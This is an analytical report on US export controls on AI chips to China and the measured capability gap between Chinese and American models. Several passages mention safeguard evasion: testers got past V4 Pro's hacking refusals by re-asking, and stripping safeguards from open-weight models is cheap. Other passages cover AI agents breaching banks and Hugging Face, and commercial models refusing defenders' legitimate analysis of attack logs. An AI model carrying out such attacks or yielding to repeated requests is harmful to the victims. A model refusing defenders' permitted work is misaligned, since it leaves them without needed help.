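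AI Futures Project expects China to make significant amounts of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement of export controls stays mediocre, or in the late 2030s if Washington enforces them strictly and extends them to key equipment and components. It accepts that China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances came only in the 2030s. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that China is catching up at all. He compared Huawei's published plans and estimated production with Nvidia's and concluded that Huawei was falling further behind.

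CSIS takes nearly the opposite view of the timing from ICLE. It expects the controls to be weakest in the near term, while China can still pool enough chips for a competitive model, and more effective later, when a single model requires millions of chips. Which view is right depends on whether China's chip production grows faster than the number of chips a frontier model needs.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) applied the long-wait case to the H200 decision in February. It argued that AI progress "seems to have hit a wall", and that if superintelligence isn't near, strict controls would mainly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. Progress since then has undercut that premise. In April Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws on its own.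 Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and METR's study followed in November. By Brookings' reasoning, this evidence strengthens the case for controls.

Another part of the Brookings argument has held up better. It said that Chinese companies were building capable models despite the controls, including one from Zhipu that relied entirely on Chinese chips. Faster AI progress doesn't weaken that point. The revenue it expected from chip sales is less certain, because Beijing has limited H200 imports. Some of the lost sales are China's choice, and lifting American controls would not necessarily bring them back.

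### What the time is for

If controls delay China but American developers keep going at full speed, the most dangerous models still arrive on the same date, and China's equivalents arrive some months later. How that interval can be used depends on the aim, and the four usual aims call for different policies.

One use of the lead is safety work. Ordinary safety rules would use up very little of it. Astral Codex Ten puts their cost at about 1% of a training run, which at tenfold growth comes to less than two days of lag. Slowing down would use up a month of the lead for every month of delay. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. But a company that slows alone loses its place to American competitors, so using the lead this way requires a rule that binds all of them. Little public evidence shows how developers divide their effort between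 capabilities and safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between the two, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study before METR reached a conclusion.

Defending software requires less time. Anthropic says access to Mythos Preview helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A lead of a few months is useful if the people who maintain important software get the best models first. Many of them work outside the United States, so the June order worked against this aim by shutting out foreigners, even those in allied countries.

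A government that wants lasting superiority needs the tightest possible controls and the fastest possible progress at home. CSIS describes the thinking behind this aim, which is that the first country to reach AGI would begin a "hundred-year dynasty". Such a government has no reason to give up any of its lead for the sake of caution. "Buying time" is a poor name for its policy because the controls have no end date.

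Washington can also trade controls for Chinese concessions, but only if it is willing to lift them and Beijing believes that it is. When Washington allowed H200 sales to China for a 25% fee, it gave up some of that bargaining power for money rather than for Chinese restraint. Anthropic expects safety talks to go best when the United States is far ahead, but a lead would not necessarily make Beijing more willing to sign an agreement.

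Washington has not chosen among these aims. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) described "mixed signals about what the United States is ultimately trying to accomplish" in the H200 licences and the simultaneous push in Congress to restrict remote access. Supporters of the controls can reply that a delay is worth having even before anyone decides how to use it. That is true of defence, because companies can start repairing software without waiting for a national strategy. It is much less true of a slowdown or a bargain, because both require the government to commit to giving something up.

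## How well the controls have held

The export controls have limited China's supply of chips more than the quality of its models. At the end of 2026, China's leading developers had a small fraction of the computing power of OpenAI or Anthropic. Yet most estimates that year put their models only three to eight months behind. Leakage, good engineering and the ease of repeating what others have already done may each explain part of that contrast. Beijing has also added to the chip shortage by keeping out chips that Washington agreed to sell.

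### Chips in use and chips in production

CSIS projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, and China would have 4.6 million. The totals are based on shipment data and forecasts by SemiAnalysis, so they represent expected deliveries rather than working machines. The Chinese total consists of 790,000 A800s and H800s, which Nvidia sold before the 2023 rule; 1.9 million H20s and B20s, Nvidia's later chips for the Chinese market; and 1.9 million Huawei Ascend chips.

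The Chinese total could be too low or too high. It leaves out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. But it also assumes that Nvidia would deliver all 1.9 million H20s and B20s, although Washington blocked H20 sales for part of 2025 and Beijing then discouraged companies from buying them. A simple count also treats weak and strong chips alike. The H20 has a total processing performance of about 2,370, so it takes nearly seven to match one H200, and 1.9 million H20s would equal only about 280,000 H200s. (The H20 is better at running models than at training them, because its memory is fast.)

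CSIS adds that China has reasons to hide its strengths as well as its weaknesses. China could, for example, put a large cluster in an aluminium smelter, whose normal power use would mask it. CSIS thinks Washington might not discover a major Chinese advance until one or two years after it happened.

A newer estimate compares companies instead of countries. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, cites a December study by the Center for Technology & Statecraft. The study projects that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips by the end of 2026. That is five times as much as ByteDance's model team and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek, which implies about 360,000 B300s for ByteDance's team and fewer than 50,000 for DeepSeek. With 50,000, DeepSeek could complete a training run of 10^26 operations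 in about four weeks, but it would have no chips left during that time for experiments or serving users.

Chinese factories are not closing the gap. Anthropic cites an estimate that puts Huawei's output, measured in total processing performance, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output can grow and still fall relative to Nvidia's, because Nvidia is making more chips and more powerful ones. In June 2026 Egypt Independent quoted Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge, as saying that Chinese developers who turn to domestic suppliers "can't get the volume."

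Chipmaking tools are one reason for the low volume. SMIC still makes its best chips without EUV machines, which requires extra exposures that take time and add defects. CSIS described reports that Huawei was testing an EUV prototype and hoped to make 5-nanometre chips by 2026 and large volumes by 2027. That schedule now looks optimistic. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a prototype in Shenzhen could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip, and that the government's target for one was 2028. Memory is another constraint. Since Washington barred sales of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, Huawei has had to rely on stockpiles, parts that evade the controls and what Chinese companies can make.

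The Chinese chips that do exist are good enough to train a competitive model. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on them. By the end of June, LongCat 2.0 was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told an interviewer that Chinese chips often run on different software systems, so developers spend extra time adapting their models to each.

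The shortage also affects services. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after Kimi K3 came out in July because it lacked the compute to serve them, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report. In that report, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that the controls had slowed the expansion of Chinese AI but not stopped its development.

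### How far behind are Chinese models?

Evaluators measure the lag in months by finding when an American model first reached a Chinese model's current score. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests on one scale. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March of that year, so it was roughly eight months behind. From 2023 to late 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

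The choice of tests can change the answer a great deal. By DeepSeek's own published results, its V4 Pro model of April 2026 was level with American models about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it eight months behind. CAISI (2026) gave it nine tests in five fields, then estimated one capability score per model with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students. The method assumes that the probability of a model solving a task is

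p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the difficulty of the task. A model earns a high θ by solving tasks that defeat most other models. On the scale CAISI uses for its results, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about twelve times the odds.

V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 on public tests. It scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on PhD-level science questions, and 97% to 100% on a mathematics contest, where both models were too near the maximum for the test to separate them. It fell much further behind on tests with unpublished questions, scoring 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% in software engineering and 46% to 79% on abstract puzzles. Developers can train on public questions, or on very similar ones, sometimes without meaning to. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result,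 but it chose its tests before seeing any scores. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly.

Kimi K3 set off the same argument in July. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Nathan Lambert estimated in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5 (*Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*).

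Government testers found Kimi K3 behind the best American models in cyber capabilities. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, while the American models averaged 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models could do rather than what the public could get from them. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, McGuire interprets the assessment as showing that Kimi K3 was about six months behind in cyber capabilities. The assessment was preliminary and provides little evidence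 about other fields.

A performance gap expressed as a percentage is harder to interpret than one expressed in months. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the figure fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. China Daily is a state newspaper, but the estimate came from an American company.

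A 3% gap in scores does not mean that China is 3% behind overall. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the gap in March at 2.7%, based on the Arena leaderboard, where people choose between two anonymous answers. If the leading model has a rating of 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and Arena's formula predicts that people will prefer its answers to the Chinese model's 56% of the time. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing that prediction.

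Some of the shortest estimates of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, found in September that the best open-weight models were 4.4 months behind the best closed ones, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Mozilla promotes open models, and its technology chief called the study partly advocacy. Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models gives a similar gap, averaging four months since January 2026. The leading open-weight models have mostly been Chinese, so these figures are a reasonable guide to the national gap, but they leave out any Chinese model whose developer keeps the weights private.

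The four-month lag that Epoch AI reports corresponds to an average gap of 8 points on its index. At the frontier's long-run rate of 14 points a year, also from Epoch AI, a gain of 8 points would take about seven months. Closed models therefore probably improved faster than that during the period the four-month figure covers, so the same gap in points translates into a shorter lag in months.

The newest results show a wider gap, but a change of test probably explains much of the increase. The model-testing company Artificial Analysis combines its results in an Intelligence Index. The company's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open model 6 points behind the leader in April, and Mozilla put the gap at 3 points in September. On 27 October Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a version that gives questions with private content or answers 60% of the weight, up from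 45%, and puts more emphasis on long, complex tasks. The best Chinese model started 12 points behind on that version.

The gap between the top American and Chinese scores had grown from 12 points to 18 by 8 December, Huxiu reported. The top American score rose from 58 to 65 and the top Chinese score from 46 to 47. The index stayed the same, so a change in the index cannot explain the wider gap. Chinese models had also lost some of their price advantage. In May CAISI had found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 a task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08.

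A widely repeated figure of nine months comes from late November. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a forecast that Chinese models may fall behind by "up to nine months" under tighter restrictions, which is not comparable with the measurements below.

| Who measured | When | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
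| DeepSeek, as interpreted by CAISI | April 2026 | V4 Pro and American models, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | V4 Pro and American models, on public and private tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | Chinese and American models | 6% |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4.4 months |
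| Bloomberg Intelligence | Reported October 2026 | Chinese and American models | About 3% |
| Artificial Analysis | December 2026 | Chinese and American models, on mostly private tests | 18 points |

The estimates that rely on private tests and compare the two countries directly deserve the most weight. They suggest that Chinese models were about eight months behind American ones in the spring and that the gap widened in November. These estimates cover only released models, and American companies have stronger unreleased ones.

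### Smuggled and rented chips

The largest known smuggling case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The charges are allegations, and prosecutors did not trace to China all of the roughly $2.5 billion of servers that the intermediary bought. Assuming $40,000 per chip, including a share of the rest of the server, $2.5 billion would buy about 62,500 chips. That is little more than 1% of CSIS's total for China, but enough for a serious training run if one developer gets them all.

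The Megaspeed case is harder to classify. The company bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia, and Nvidia has said it found no evidence that any were diverted to China. If the chips stayed there and Chinese customers used them over the internet, no smuggling took place, and American export rules generally allowed such remote use until November 2026.

Renting chips abroad seems to have mattered more to the best Chinese models than smuggling did. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. McGuire repeats the White House's statement that Moonshot trained the model on banned American chips in Thailand. Alibaba reportedly used Nvidia chips that another company operated for it in the Malaysian state of Johor.

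The November rule on overseas data centres should show how much Chinese developers depend on rented chips. According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times, Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. Kimi K4 would then arrive in about mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on the same story. Z.ai is less exposed because it has started using its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

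The market may already have reacted. Asian data centres have approached American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the hourly price of renting a B300 fell by 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The fall is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, though a few weeks of prices are weak evidence.

### The distillation accusations

In 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of copying American models on an industrial scale. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reported the accusation in September. The agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation was "the core" of their development strategy. Also in September,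 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning, the intermediate working a model does before it answers.

The companies have said little in reply. Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai immediately answered Reuters's questions in November. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train its earlier models on OpenAI's answers, but that some were on web pages it had collected. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique and treats the American campaign as political. This argument addresses whether distillation is wrong but does not settle how much of it took place.

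Judging by the agencies' figures, distillation is unlikely to explain most of what Chinese models can do. A main training run uses trillions of tokens, so billions of copied ones would be a small addition. The copied tokens could still matter in the later stages of training, when a developer uses a much smaller set of good examples to teach the model to reason or use tools. The reported attempts to obtain OpenAI's hidden reasoning would fit that purpose.

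The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats Kimi K3's weak cyber results as support for the accusations that Moonshot copied from American models. A developer that did so might learn little about hacking, because those models' safeguards block many hacking requests. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking than into ordinary programming.

Other analysts give more credit to Moonshot's engineering. Lambert describes Kimi K3 as the product of competent work on data, algorithms, model design and training tasks. Mowshowitz argues in *On Kimi K3* that the model performs about as well as its size would suggest, and that a preliminary score puts it exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. If Moonshot had found a powerful new shortcut, its score would probably be above the trend, though the trend itself could already reflect a steady level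 of copying.

The best evidence that distillation matters is that Chinese developers' work reportedly slowed when American companies made it harder to distill their models. One of Reuters's sources said that better safeguards were partly to blame for the delay to GLM-5.5, which Z.ai had planned to release in November. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the safeguards had slowed its work too, and the company has turned to Google's and Meta's models instead. The sources are anonymous, but their accounts go against the companies' interest in appearing self-sufficient.

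### The controls or China's own choices?

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, attributes China's large and growing shortage of compute to the export controls. Chan told Congress that the controls and a lack of capital both caused the shortage, and that start-ups felt it most. Lack of capital is not the whole explanation, because at least some Chinese companies seem able to afford more chips than they can legally import. Moonshot rents chips in other countries, and smugglers can make a profit only if Chinese buyers will pay more than the normal price.

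Beijing has added to the shortage by limiting H200 imports. The roughly 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong have about as much processing power as 260,000 B300s, more than five times DeepSeek's whole supply. If ByteDance received all of them, its compute would grow by about 70% but would still be only about a third of OpenAI's. So Beijing's import limits explain a good part of the current shortage, but lifting them would not give any Chinese developer as much compute as the American leaders. The American controls probably influenced Beijing's decision, because they showed that Washington could cut off supplies at any time.

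The controls' effect on model quality is harder to isolate. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the lag formula gives a lag of about 19 months for a compute ratio of 36 to 1, and about eight months for 5 to 1. DeepSeek's measured lag in the spring was eight months. The ratio may have been lower then, but DeepSeek still seems to have done better than would be expected from its chips alone. Copying and efficient engineering would both shorten the lag, and the lag alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

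The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, too late to affect models released two weeks later, so it can't have caused the widening gap in November. More likely causes are the longer-standing chip shortage, the safeguards against distillation and faster progress at the American companies. The companies adopted those safeguards themselves, so the export controls would not account for all of the slowdown even if it continues.

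The significance of China's lag also depends on how much of its progress relies on America's. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate capabilities that China develops with its own chips, people and data from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and other routes. They ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If Chinese developers mostly follow American models, they would slow down too. If their progress is mostly their own, they would keep advancing and catch up.

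The next Chinese releases will help distinguish between these explanations. If Moonshot's Kimi K4 arrives only in mid-2027 while Z.ai, which uses Chinese chips, keeps closer to its schedule, rented American chips were probably a large part of Moonshot's success. If both companies fall equally far behind, the safeguards against distillation would be a more likely cause.

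## Failed containment

Containment will have failed if Chinese models match American ones while the controls are still in force. That could happen in four ways, each with its own signs.

| Kind of failure | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | China obtains American chips, rented computing power or model outputs despite the rules | Chinese progress slows sharply whenever Washington closes a route |
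| Substitution | China makes chips and tools that can replace foreign ones | Chinese developers train frontier models on domestic chips, and have enough of them to serve users too |
| Irrelevance | Better methods reduce the need for chips | Chinese models keep pace although the compute gap stays wide and distillation has stopped |
| Defection | Allied governments or companies supply what Washington withholds | Allied sales to China rise as American ones fall |

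Leakage would have to be enormous to close the gap on its own. If the United States has 11 times as much effective compute as China and both totals grow tenfold a year, China is about a year behind. To cut that lag to one month, China would need 83% of the American total, nine times what it has now. The servers in the Supermicro case would have added little more than 1% to China's stock of AI chips. Rented chips add more, but leakage is more likely to help one favoured developer catch up than a whole industry.

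Efficient methods help the trailing country less than they seem to, because both countries can use them. When DeepSeek publishes a technique, American companies can apply it to far more chips, so the United States keeps the same proportional lead. Efficiency would close the gap only if China kept its best methods secret or extra compute stopped improving models. But controls can fail much sooner if they are meant to keep China from reaching a specific dangerous capability. If a model needs a certain level of skill to break into a bank's computers, each gain in efficiency reduces the number of chips needed to reach that level, even if the United States stays ahead.

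Substitution has started, as Meituan's LongCat 2.0 showed, but China still makes too few chips for it to go far.

### When a delay counts as failure

A control that breaks down after ten years may still have served its purpose if the government wanted time to repair important software or negotiate a treaty, because ten years would be ample for either. It would have failed if the government wanted permanent superiority.

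The length of the delay also depends on what would have happened without the controls. If China makes competitive chips in 2034 but would otherwise have made them in 2031, the controls will have delayed it by three years, despite being in force for twelve. The delay may be shorter if the controls pushed Beijing to invest more in its own chips.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours the controls, denies that they provoked China's drive for self-sufficiency. Its *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) points out that Beijing has funded its chip industry on a large scale since 2014, so the controls did not start the programme, but they may have sped it up or redirected it. FDD also argues that controls need not be leak-proof, because they are meant to raise costs, slow China down and limit what it can build. Almost any control would pass that test, but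 it is harder to show that the benefits of the delay outweighed the drawbacks and that someone used the extra time.

### CoCom, 1949–1994

The longest test of such a policy is the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which eventually had seventeen members. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, Texas National Security Review, 2025) describes how CoCom worked. Officials met in Paris to agree on lists of technologies with military uses, including computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools. No treaty bound the members. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, and during the détente of the 1970s exceptions numbered in the thousands each year.

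The Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades, so if CoCom was meant to prevent that, it failed. It may have done better at keeping the West ahead in technology. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that the controls had helped give the United States a lead of about two to five years in electronics. A later Pentagon study, based on documents from a Soviet defector, found that the lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and both came from a department that wanted strong controls. Neither shows how much of the lead was due to the controls.

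The best-known breach came to light in 1987, when American analysts found that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers than before. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which ended up at a Leningrad shipyard. As a result, NATO found it harder to track Soviet submarines. Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were already selling similar equipment. The French government defended those sales on the grounds that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well".

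Lind and Mastanduno conclude from CoCom's history that control lists grow, goods leak and allies quarrel. Lists grow both because the same technology serves civilians and soldiers and because politicians don't want to look weak. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979 in trucks from a factory with Western equipment, Washington pressed for tighter limits even on ordinary personal computers. American chip controls expanded in a similar way from 2022 to 2024. Washington has since loosened some of them, licensing H200 sales and repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, so growth isn't inevitable. Lind and Mastanduno also warn against giving up controls in return for other concessions, citing the summer of 2025, when Washington allowed sales of the H20 and of chip-design software, reportedly in exchange for Chinese minerals.

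The Soviet state was often responsible for the leaks. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers were stealing foreign technology, some of them working from a consulate near Silicon Valley. China has further options, such as renting chips over the internet and hacking.

The worst quarrel among the allies began after Poland declared martial law in 1981. Washington imposed sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline and extended them to European companies, whose governments told them to ignore the sanctions. The foreign direct product rule now gives Washington a similar power over foreign firms, and a former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed to limit its chipmaking exports only "under significant duress." Allies have more to lose this time, because China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whereas the Warsaw Pact accounted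 for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade. Defection has been limited so far, but the Dutch government declined to intervene when Washington objected to ASML filling Chinese orders for older lithography machines.

### Why China is a harder target

CoCom's record probably makes export controls look more effective than they were, because the Soviet economy made poor use of the technology it obtained. Trying new technology put factory managers at risk of missing their quotas. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western plant, the West was using newer technology. In one case, plant managers made British exporters of chemical equipment rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and making three anticlockwise turns.

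Chinese companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology. They drew on Australian research and Californian venture capital to build a solar industry that now supplies 80% of the world's solar cell exports. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips, made without EUV machines, are another example. Lind and Mastanduno also suggest that scarcity may be making Chinese companies more innovative. Their main example is DeepSeek, but one company's success cannot show what Chinese developers would have achieved with more chips.

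China also still faces the Soviet Union's problem of copying technology that keeps advancing. Huawei's output is growing more slowly than Nvidia's, so China could be excellent at absorbing technology and still remain behind in chips for years.

### Narrower chokepoints

The strongest reason to expect more from today's controls than from CoCom's is that few companies make the critical products. CoCom tried to restrict goods ranging from computers to power-generating equipment, many of which could be made by many firms. FDD emphasises lithography, high-bandwidth memory and chip-design software, and three or fewer companies dominate each of those markets. An EUV lithography machine is also harder to smuggle than AI chips, several of which fit in a shoebox, because it is about as big as a bus and needs regular service from its maker.

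Lind and Mastanduno accept that this concentration helps the controls, though they consider every other condition worse than it was under CoCom. Concentration also makes each ally more important. If the Netherlands licensed EUV exports to China, no other country's controls could make up for it.

The controls on chips themselves are weaker. FDD argued in September 2025 that black markets cannot support the long training runs that frontier models need, because they supply chips in small, irregular batches without warranties. The Supermicro charges and Moonshot's reported use of rented American chips make that argument harder to defend. If containment fails in the next few years, leaked chips and copied models are more likely causes than a Chinese EUV machine.

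### Cyber and military capability

China may already have come close to parity in AI that can build exploits, or working attacks on software flaws. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report describing an American developer's examination of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The developer had reported in September that the model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

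The committees do not name the developer, which presumably competes with Z.ai, and the finding covers only one skill. The gaps were wider in other tests. CAISI judged that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, matched the cyber skills of an American model four months older, and in July Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models. But even a lead of several months would not protect the United States from a capable Chinese attacker, whose model only has to find a flaw that nobody has repaired.

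Analysts disagree about how much the Chinese military would gain. FDD expects AI to help it with command decisions, autonomous weapons and target recognition. The Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes the controls, argues that the companies building China's best models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military. The House committees dispute this in at least one case and devote an annex of their report to Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. A company's connections matter less for open-weight models, because an army can download them without the developer's help.

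An army can be dangerous without the best model. Lind and Mastanduno point out that the Soviet Union threatened NATO for decades with inferior technology. Near parity might even reassure both governments, since fear of permanent inferiority could motivate a pre-emptive attack. Armies also need data, training and years of testing to adopt AI, so two armies with equally good models would not immediately be equally capable.

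### Open-weight release

If a Chinese company catches up and publishes its model's weights, the capability spreads far beyond China. American chip controls offer only limited help. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that they may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. One candidate is the computing power needed to run a large model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. Most small groups don't have access to that many, but anyone who can rent a server cluster could still run the model.

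Removing a published model's safeguards costs little. The House committees put the cost for Z.ai's model at a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got round these refusals by asking again. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far.

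Bank hacks in South Korea showed how such models can help criminals. Reports of breaches at banks and other lenders began on 30 September 2026. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported that the breaches affected at least seven institutions and exposed the data of at least 68,000 people. The security company CrowdStrike said the attacker might be a Chinese speaker seeking money, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*. The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that finds security weaknesses autonomously, with models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. The House committees treat the case as a warning about Chinese AI. But CrowdStrike's account also includes two American products, the model Grok 4.6 and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, so keeping Chinese models off the internet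 might not have prevented the attacks.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Commey shows how little of it they may be able to use. Suppose selected defenders get a model first and the developer publishes it τ years later. The chance that a given defender finishes installing protection before the release, and before a skilled attacker gets an equivalent model elsewhere, is

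P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^−(μ + λ)τ)

where μ is the rate at which defenders finish and λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute. Commey's illustrative values are 2.5 and 0.95 a year, so defenders take about five months on average and attackers about a year. With a five-month head start, the defender succeeds 55% of the time. With two weeks, the figure is 9%. Even if the developer never published the model, it would be only 72%, because some attackers would find a substitute first.

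In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Such safeguards may deter casual users even if they can be removed.

Open weights also help defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but these rejected the requests because the material contained real attack commands. They then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence private. Whether publishing a model's weights does more good than harm depends largely on who would otherwise lack access to it. Sophisticated attackers can often steal or copy a closed model, while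 small organisations usually cannot, so withholding a model sometimes delays defenders more than attackers.

Chinese companies may publish fewer model weights as they approach the frontier. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes a policy that DeepSeek adopted in December. The company compares each model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It can publish a model that is weaker in these areas than the best open-weight model, but one that matches or beats it needs further analysis and approval. DeepSeek will not publish the weights of a model that reaches the global frontier without documented evidence that the model is safely below the company's red lines.

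Under this policy, catching up with American companies would make DeepSeek more cautious about publishing. But the middle threshold rises whenever a rival publishes a stronger model, allowing DeepSeek to publish stronger models without extra review. The policy is also voluntary, and Beijing has not settled its position. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi Jinping called in July for both open source and "security and controllability."

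### Do close races make developers careless?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argues in *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) that near-equal capabilities would probably set off a race to the bottom in standards, because China is unlikely to cooperate. It considers China's weak safety culture the greatest source of catastrophic AI risk and wants the United States to extend its lead as far as possible. A longer lead leaves more time for testing. A company twelve months ahead can spend three months testing a model and still release it nine months before its rival, but if it is only one month ahead, the same tests put it two months behind.

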